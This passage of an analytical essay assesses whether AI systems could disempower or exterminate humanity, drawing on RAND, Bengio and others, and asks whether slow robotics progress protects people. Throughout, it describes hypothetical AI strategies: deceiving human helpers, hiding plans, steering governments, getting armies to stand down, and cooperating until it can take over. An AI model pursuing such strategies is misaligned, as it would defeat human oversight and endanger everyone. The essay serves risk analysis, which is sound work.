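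The reply therefore shows that AI rule could survive without force as long as serious opposition stayed small and lacked influence, perhaps for decades in a rich and contented country. It doesn't show that AI rule could survive once opposition spread to influential people. On the strict reading, the system would then lose. On the proxy reading, it could call on the police, provided they had stayed loyal while others turned against it. Police loyalty can fail even after a long rule, as it did when the police in Belgrade decided not to shoot after Milošević had ruled Serbia for more than a decade.

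## Why the same means could not exterminate humanity

Police can keep an AI system in power by arresting only some people. To exterminate humanity, they would have to kill everyone, including one another. This is the main reason to accept the premise that persuasion, wealth and lawful authority cannot kill every human being. If the premise is true, an AI system would need far more weapons, robots and machinery under its own command to exterminate humanity than to disempower it.

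### Ruling most people and killing all of them

If 99.9 percent of the world's eight billion people cooperated with an AI system, it could ignore most of the eight million who opposed it. If it killed 99.9 percent of people instead, the eight million survivors could rebuild. RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. On that estimate, an attempt at extermination could fail if it left one person in two million alive.

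People who are hard to reach matter much more for exterminating humanity than for ruling it. A family that grows its own food on a remote island has almost no influence over civilisation, so an AI system could disempower humanity without contacting them, but it would have to find them to exterminate humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

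Even conquerors with armies rarely need to kill many people. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of nine million, and the country surrendered. That count leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the fighting that week.

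### What extinction would require

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, May 2025), Vermeer and two colleagues asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tested this hypothesis against nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

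The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but could not rule it out through engineered disease. The team also concluded that deliberately heating the planet could make it uninhabitable, but was unsure what AI would contribute. Vermeer stresses that none of these scenarios could happen by accident and that all of them would be immensely difficult to carry out.

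The team concluded that an AI system would fail unless it had all of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Disempowerment requires only the ability to persuade or deceive people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that it could happen gradually, nobody has to intend it. Human workers could keep running the power stations and factories, so an AI system would not have to control those facilities or do without their staff.

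RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* identifies three ways people could lose influence: fewer humans hold decision-making roles, AI systems gain decision-making power, or AI systems control which options reach the humans who decide. In the third case, for example, a finance minister might see only the three budget options her AI system has selected. All three concern who makes decisions, and none requires an AI system to operate a machine.

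The Existential Risk Observatory fairly objects that Vermeer's team gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to the three threats they studied. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. RAND's analysis therefore shows that killing everyone by known means would be very hard, but it cannot rule out easier means being developed later.

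### Why human helpers would stop

An AI system without machines of its own would need people to do the physical work of killing, and history suggests it might find them. After the Dutch surrender, the German occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with help from Dutch officials and police. Control of the country made the killing much easier. But the perpetrators expected to survive it, and thousands of Jews stayed alive by hiding, even in a small country whose officials had registered them.

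People who want to kill nearly everyone usually want to spare themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out deadly attacks in the 1990s, wanted to wipe out humanity except for its own several thousand members. Vermeer thinks about that many people could revive the species, so humanity might have survived even if the cult had succeeded.

An AI system could deceive its helpers, since people who don't know what they are contributing to have no reason to stop. But the deception would become harder to maintain as people died. By the time billions were dead, the remaining helpers would have strong reason to suspect the system, and it would still need them to find the people who had fled or hidden, which is the hardest part. A few helpers might want everyone dead, including themselves, but there would have to be enough of them, and they would have to be organised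 enough, to search the whole planet. They would then all have to die too.

An AI system might stop running before it could kill everyone. RAND's team judged that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". For example, the drivers who deliver fuel for data centres' generators would be dead or in hiding. An AI system whose goals required it to keep running would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive, at least until machines could replace them.

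### The two readings compared

The table shows how the consistency rule applies to disempowerment and extermination, on the strict reading (no one uses force) and on the proxy reading (humans may use force for the AI system).

| | Strict reading | Proxy reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disempowerment | Possible but fragile, because it lasts only while serious opposition stays small and lacks influence | Much easier, because police can deal with opponents for as long as they stay loyal |
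| Extermination | Impossible by definition, though humanity might still end through childlessness or neglect | Humans could cause enormous loss of life, but would probably stop long before killing everyone |

A fair comparison of disempowerment and extermination assumes the AI system has the same means in both cases, since a system that can get a police force to arrest its opponents can probably also get someone to fire a gun.

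Neglect without physical force could probably not kill everyone, though many people could die in the absolute form of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, especially those who rely on hospitals or live in large cities. Hungry people would take food from the nearest farm unless someone used force to stop them, and others would grow their own. The firms that had outbid them could prevent this by ruining the land, but that would be physical force.

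### A war that kills everyone

One objection is that an AI system could trick nuclear powers into fighting each other, so it might not need anyone who was willing to exterminate humanity. Starting such a war would take much less persuasion than ruling a country does. The system might only have to persuade a few leaders, and soldiers who believed they were defending their families would do the fighting.

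A nuclear war could be the worst event in history without ending humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites estimates that over two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and over five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Most would die of famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Other researchers expect less smoke and fewer deaths. Even under the higher estimate, around three billion people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. RAND's team reached a similar conclusion after considering the use of every warhead in the world.

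However, RAND's team warns that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to sustain the species, because a small and impoverished population might not survive another disaster. An AI system that started the war could not count on another disaster happening, and it would probably have lost the data centres and power supply it needed to cause one.

War therefore does not show that an AI system could reliably exterminate humanity through human helpers, but the premise is still not very reassuring, because war shows that the same helpers might kill most of the people alive.

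### A world without children

Humanity could also end without anyone being killed, if people stopped having children. Strictly speaking, this would be extinction but not extermination, though the difference would hardly matter to someone who wants humanity to continue. Voluntary childlessness is also the only route to extinction that clearly fits a strict reading of "without physical force".

Birth rates in most rich countries have fallen below the level needed to keep the population steady, without anyone planning it. South Korean women averaged about 0.75 children each in 2024, despite years of expensive government efforts to raise the number. An AI system that gave people pleasant company and a reason to put off having a family might lower birth rates further without mentioning children.

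Extinction through low birth rates would take centuries. If women everywhere had one child on average from now on, each generation would be a little under half the size of the one before, and the population would take about 20 generations, or 600 years, to fall from eight billion to four thousand. For the decline to continue that long, no large group could return to having bigger families.

Some groups would almost certainly keep having larger families than others. The Amish, a Christian community in North America that avoids many modern technologies, number about 400,000 and have doubled roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would reach eight billion in under 300 years, though land and other resources would run short first. If an AI persuaded everyone outside such groups to have no children, the groups would eventually make up the whole population, and many of their members would be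 people who never talk to AI systems.

Persuading everyone to have no children at all would be faster, but the agreement would have to hold for nearly half a century, until the youngest girls alive today were too old to conceive. Even then, humanity would not be extinct. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that losing the ability to reproduce leads to extinction only under further assumptions about biology and technology. People might still change their minds and have children using frozen embryos or new fertility treatments.

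This route requires near-total, lasting persuasion, which no experiment has come close to demonstrating. An AI system capable of such persuasion could rule the world much more easily than it could exterminate humanity.

### Killing people later

The most serious objection is that, even if persuasion and money cannot kill everyone, an AI system might use them to take control and then acquire means that can. The Existential Risk Observatory argues that taking control is much easier than killing everyone, and that an AI system in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

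*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks (2025)* describes how this might begin. An AI system with strong persuasive abilities could steer politics towards more data centres, lighter AI regulation and faster progress in robotics, and people would then build the machines the system had lacked. It could do this openly, because these policies already have supporters who want growth, cheaper goods or help caring for the old.

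Those machines could also change how the system treats people. While it depends on human workers, it would harm itself by killing them. Bales points out that if humans provide nothing of value to AI systems, the systems lose one incentive not to harm them.

A rough calculation shows how little protection the physical bar would then give. The numbers are guesses. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems disempower humanity permanently, a 90 percent chance that capable machines exist at some point afterwards, and a 20 percent chance that the systems then use them to kill everyone. The probability of extinction by this route is

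0.10 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 1.8 percent.

If the machines were certain to exist, the figure would rise only to 2 percent. After a permanent loss of control, the AI systems would have plenty of time to get the machines, so the risk would depend almost entirely on what those systems were trying to do.

The premise holds despite this objection, because it is only that persuasion, wealth and law cannot do the killing themselves. But disempowerment could be a step towards extermination, and the difficulty of physically killing everyone mainly delays it. The delay could still be valuable, because people who were alive and still needed would have a chance to take back control before the machines arrived, as long as the system had not yet achieved lock-in.

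Disempowerment also would not necessarily lead to extermination. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each stage on the way to an existential catastrophe needs its own evidence. A system that wanted all land for its own purposes might have a reason to get rid of people, but one with modest goals might leave them alone, as most governments do with people who neither help nor threaten them.

### How far apart the two bars are

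On the strict reading, the gap is absolute, but mostly because of what the words mean, so it tells us little about the danger.

On the proxy reading, the gap between disempowering humanity and exterminating it is a matter of fact, and it looks wide. An AI system could in principle rule through people without controlling any machines. To kill everyone, it would need machines that could find survivors in every part of the world, and others that could run the power stations once no engineers were left. New technology might narrow the gap by reducing these requirements, but no comparable machines exist today.

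Disempowerment has few physical requirements, but that does not make it likely. An AI system that controlled enough machines would hardly need to persuade anyone, but one without them would need officials, voters and police in many countries to keep cooperating for decades. Suppose it had to win over ten governments and had a 70 percent chance with each. If the outcomes were independent, its chance of winning over all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. That chance would be higher if all ten governments took advice from the same system, and lower if some changed course after seeing what had happened to the others.

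Extermination becomes easier as machines improve, while disempowerment without force becomes easier as AI systems get better at persuading people and coordinating with one another. Those abilities might develop much sooner than the machines. They might also level off while people can still refuse to cooperate, and then not needing machines would not help the AI systems much.

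## Whether slow progress in robotics is still reassuring

An AI system might learn to persuade people years before it had capable robots, and many people find this gap reassuring. Without robots, an AI system can't defend a data centre, mine copper or replace a burned-out transformer. It would lose a fight with any army, and it would stop running soon after the people who maintain it stopped working. If robotics progresses slowly, people should have years to find out which AI systems are dangerous and switch them off.

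### What robots can do in late 2026

Robots are already common in factories. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) report that a record 5 million industrial robots were operating in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. There are now 152 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees worldwide, and South Korea has the most, with 1,066. But a typical industrial robot is an arm that welds or lifts the same parts all day, and it can't leave the production line to mend a power cable. Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, and nearly half of those move goods.

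Humanoid robots matter more here, because they could use existing stairs, tools and vehicles. The market research firm IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000 shipped in 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates from 19,100 to over 30,000 for the first half of 2026 alone. The highest figure comes from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese makers. IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint, another research firm, put the total for the first nine months at more than 38,000.

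Few of these robots do work that an AI system would need. IDC found that more than 85 percent of the humanoids in use in 2025 gave performances, taught, guided visitors or collected data. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts manufacturing at 13 percent of shipments and warehousing at 5 percent. A different count in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, but "commercial" may well include robots that greet shoppers. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from places like theme parks and shops, while factory and warehouse projects were still proofs of concept.

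Hands are a large part of the difficulty in robotics. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* notes that humanoids meant to fill gaps in the workforce still need to reach human dexterity and productivity. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where software guides a robot through 50 household chores in a simulated home, the winning entry scored 26 percent, even with credit for partly finished chores. That result is a year old, but real homes are messier than simulated ones.

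Robot makers describe faster progress. Agibot, the largest maker of humanoids, says its robots sort good products from faulty ones in a factory with a 100 percent success rate, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). This is a company's claim about one task. Its claim that the first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones one to two weeks, may be more important. If other tasks follow the same pattern, robots could spread through factories quickly once they can do the work.

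Robots' slow progress on household chores is poor evidence about how soon armies will have machines that can kill without a human operator, because weapons don't need hands. GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a summary of a paper by Jake Steckler, describes cheap, semi-autonomous drones as already changing warfare in Ukraine and the Middle East. It also reports that the US military is finding AI easier to adopt for intelligence analysis and decision support than for machines that move.

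*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude in Operation Epic Fury through Maven, a military software platform. Nuclear weapons are a lower priority, according to War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), and in November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of them. For now, then, military AI mostly influences people who still operate the weapons themselves.

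### Why armed forces would be hard to take over

Steckler, who served as a US Army aviation officer, gives the most detailed reasons to doubt that AI systems could soon seize military power. An AI system would have to want to do it and be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. The system could take control of existing weapons, build its own, or convince armed forces not to fight.

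To take control of existing weapons, an AI would have to deal with an enormous organisation. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its military equipment, which is usually under physical guard and not connected to the internet. Steckler, one of hundreds of company commanders, was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. AI agents that controlled the whole internet and power grid could have disabled almost none of it. Even the drones that armies call "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots, and crews still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

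The military might replace this equipment with machines an AI system could control, but armed forces change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Steckler accepts that a superintelligent system might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. The strength of this argument depends on whether the obstacles are independent. Suppose there are five obstacles, and an AI system has a 50 percent chance of overcoming each. If they are independent, its chance of overcoming all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent.

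But the same ability might help with all of them. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems turn out to be very good at this sort of thing, with a 90 percent chance at each obstacle, or bad at it, with a 10 percent chance. The average chance at each obstacle is still 50 percent, but the chance of getting past all five is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a long list of obstacles is less reassuring when we don't know how capable the system will be. Some obstacles do seem independent of its abilities, though, since no software, however intelligent, can start a helicopter it isn't connected to.

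Convincing armed forces not to fight requires no robots. An AI system might threaten or cajole a few political or military leaders into ordering everyone else to stand down. A large army gives less protection against this, because even two million troops take orders from a small number of people, and an order to stay in barracks is easier to obey than an order to shoot. The troops would still have to comply, though, and some officers might suspect that something was wrong.

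### Taking power without a fight

An AI system that relied on persuasion, wealth and lawful authority might never have to face the army. Armed forces in a democracy obey the elected government. If ministers followed an AI system's advice, soldiers who did their duty would be defending a government the system had influenced. The discipline and physical security that Steckler describes would then protect the system's position.

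In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues accept that a rogue AI would need people to act in the physical world until robots were as dexterous and as common as humans, and that it would depend on human industry for energy and hardware. But they think superhuman persuasion could secure this help. Where power is concentrated, an AI would need to influence only the leaders, who can direct everyone else. It might offer a dictator technological or political advantages in return for help.

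Trying to persuade people is risky for an AI system because anyone who refuses may reveal part of its plan. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system could reduce this risk by building trust first, then nudging someone who was already choosing between two options towards the one it preferred. This seems plausible for small decisions, but it is less clear that a series of nudges could get a dictator to give up real control, since dictators tend to be suspicious of anyone they depend on. The experiments on persuasion, in which most effects faded within months, don't show that AI systems have the ability such a plan would require.

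Slow robotics therefore gives good protection against some dangers and almost none against others.

| What an AI system might try to do | Does a lack of capable robots prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| Find and kill survivors all over the world | Yes |
| Run power stations, chip factories and repairs without people | Yes |
| Defeat an army | Mostly, though armed drones need no hands |
| Get people to use force on its behalf | No |
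| Change what voters and officials believe | No |
| Control companies and pay people | No |
| Steer lawful decisions | No |

A system without robots would also have a reason to behave well. Bengio and colleagues think that people and an AI system might reach a mutually beneficial deal while each needed the other, much as a predator would starve if it hunted its prey to extinction. They expect such a deal to last only until the system could take over. A long period of cooperation would then be weak evidence that the system was safe, because a dangerous system that needed people would cooperate too.

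### Whether people would use their bargaining power

As long as AI systems need human workers, those workers can strike or cut off the electricity. This is the most valuable protection that slow robotics offers, but it works only if people decide to use it. A grid engineer might be someone who would never knowingly work for an AI ruler. Her employer is an electricity company with a human board, her pay arrives on time, and an elected government regulates the company. If an AI system steered both the board and the government, she could still shut down its data centres, but she would see no reason to.

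People would probably notice an army of robots. Several firms already count humanoid shipments, and although their totals differ by more than 10,000, they are accurate enough to distinguish twenty thousand robots from twenty million. Nobody publishes a similar count of government decisions that follow an AI system's advice. A country that took slow progress in robotics as a sign of safety might therefore watch for a danger that was years away and not notice that it was already losing control by other means.

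Workers can have bargaining power without noticing who is in charge. Those who can no longer afford rent may strike without knowing that an AI system set their wages, and a system that needed their labor would have to respond. Slow progress in robotics therefore protects better against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, because people who live comfortably have little reason to strike.

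AI could also weaken workers' bargaining power without automating their jobs. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI systems to direct human manual workers before robots can do their jobs. An AI system might watch and listen to workers through their phones and tell them how to do the work better. A newcomer with such instructions could do work that used to take years of training, so workers would become easier to replace.

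In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 American air traffic controllers who had gone on strike. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking controllers kept many flights running, but training enough replacements took years. If AI could shorten that training to weeks, employers would have much less to fear from a strike. AI systems would still need workers as a group, but any particular group of engineers would find it harder to bargain. Skilled workers might lose more bargaining power than cleaners or porters, whose employers can already replace them quickly.

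### How long AI systems would need people

How much time slow progress in robotics gives us depends on how quickly capable robots would spread once someone had built them. Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, use the term "industrial explosion" for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to move more slowly than that process, because physical tasks are more varied than office work, companies have less data on how people do them, and factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train.

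AI systems could begin expanding industry without any robots, by directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive, better-run firms might produce three times as much, and the number of manual workers might double as office workers lost their jobs. Multiplying these gives twelve, which they round down to ten. They assume that average firms could match the best ones, and that millions of office workers would take up manual work. Those workers could refuse, but a government might welcome the extra output and the jobs.

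Robots would eventually do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast the number of robots could then double. The first uses the output of American factories, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

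The second calculation asks how soon a humanoid robot could earn back its own cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average worker, would do about six times as much, worth $240,000. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in

100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or about five months.

Building new factories takes longer and costs more than using existing ones, so Davidson and Hadshar raise their estimate to one or two years. They then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the cost. Robots have become cheaper since they wrote. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* (2026) cites IDC figures that put the average price of a humanoid at $29,600, down from $37,000. But most of today's robots entertain visitors or collect data,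 and one that could do an electrician's job might cost far more.

Growth could then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the world starts with 60,000 humanoids, roughly the number shipped since the start of 2025, six doublings would give about 4 million, which might be enough to run the most important power stations, chip factories and repair services. Fifteen doublings would give about 2 billion, perhaps enough to do most of the world's physical work.

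| How the growth goes | Years to 4 million robots | Years to 2 billion robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every doubling takes one year | 6 | 15 |
| The first takes one year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| The first takes three years, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings | 13.5 | 17.4 |

Once robots can do all the work of making robots, an AI system might therefore stop needing people within five years, or it might need them for more than a decade. Robots are far from that point now. Slow progress delays it, but doesn't show that growth would be slow afterwards.

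There are good reasons to expect a robot build-up to take longer than the faster estimates suggest. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note, and they put the first doubling at about a year in one place and a few years in another. They accept that regulation could slow this, and that other equipment might not become cheaper as quickly as robots. Robots also depend on long supply chains. If the only factory that makes a certain bearing still needs human workers, every robot that uses the bearing depends on them too. Steckler's examples suggest that large organisations can take decades to replace old equipment even when something better is available.

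Commercial forecasts make a doubling time of a year look less extraordinary. IDC expects companies to ship 750,000 humanoid robots in 2030, Webtekno reports, and Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 in 2026. These figures imply that annual shipments would double about once a year. But that growth starts from a very small number and relies on people making the robots in ordinary factories, so it doesn't show that robots could build more robots without human help.

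The time available might also differ between countries. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in an industrial explosion, perhaps even after losing the race to develop the most capable AI. Bengio has argued that such governments, which lack some checks and balances, are more likely to make mistakes that help a rogue AI gain power. The country where an AI system had to persuade the fewest people might therefore also be the one that built robots fastest.
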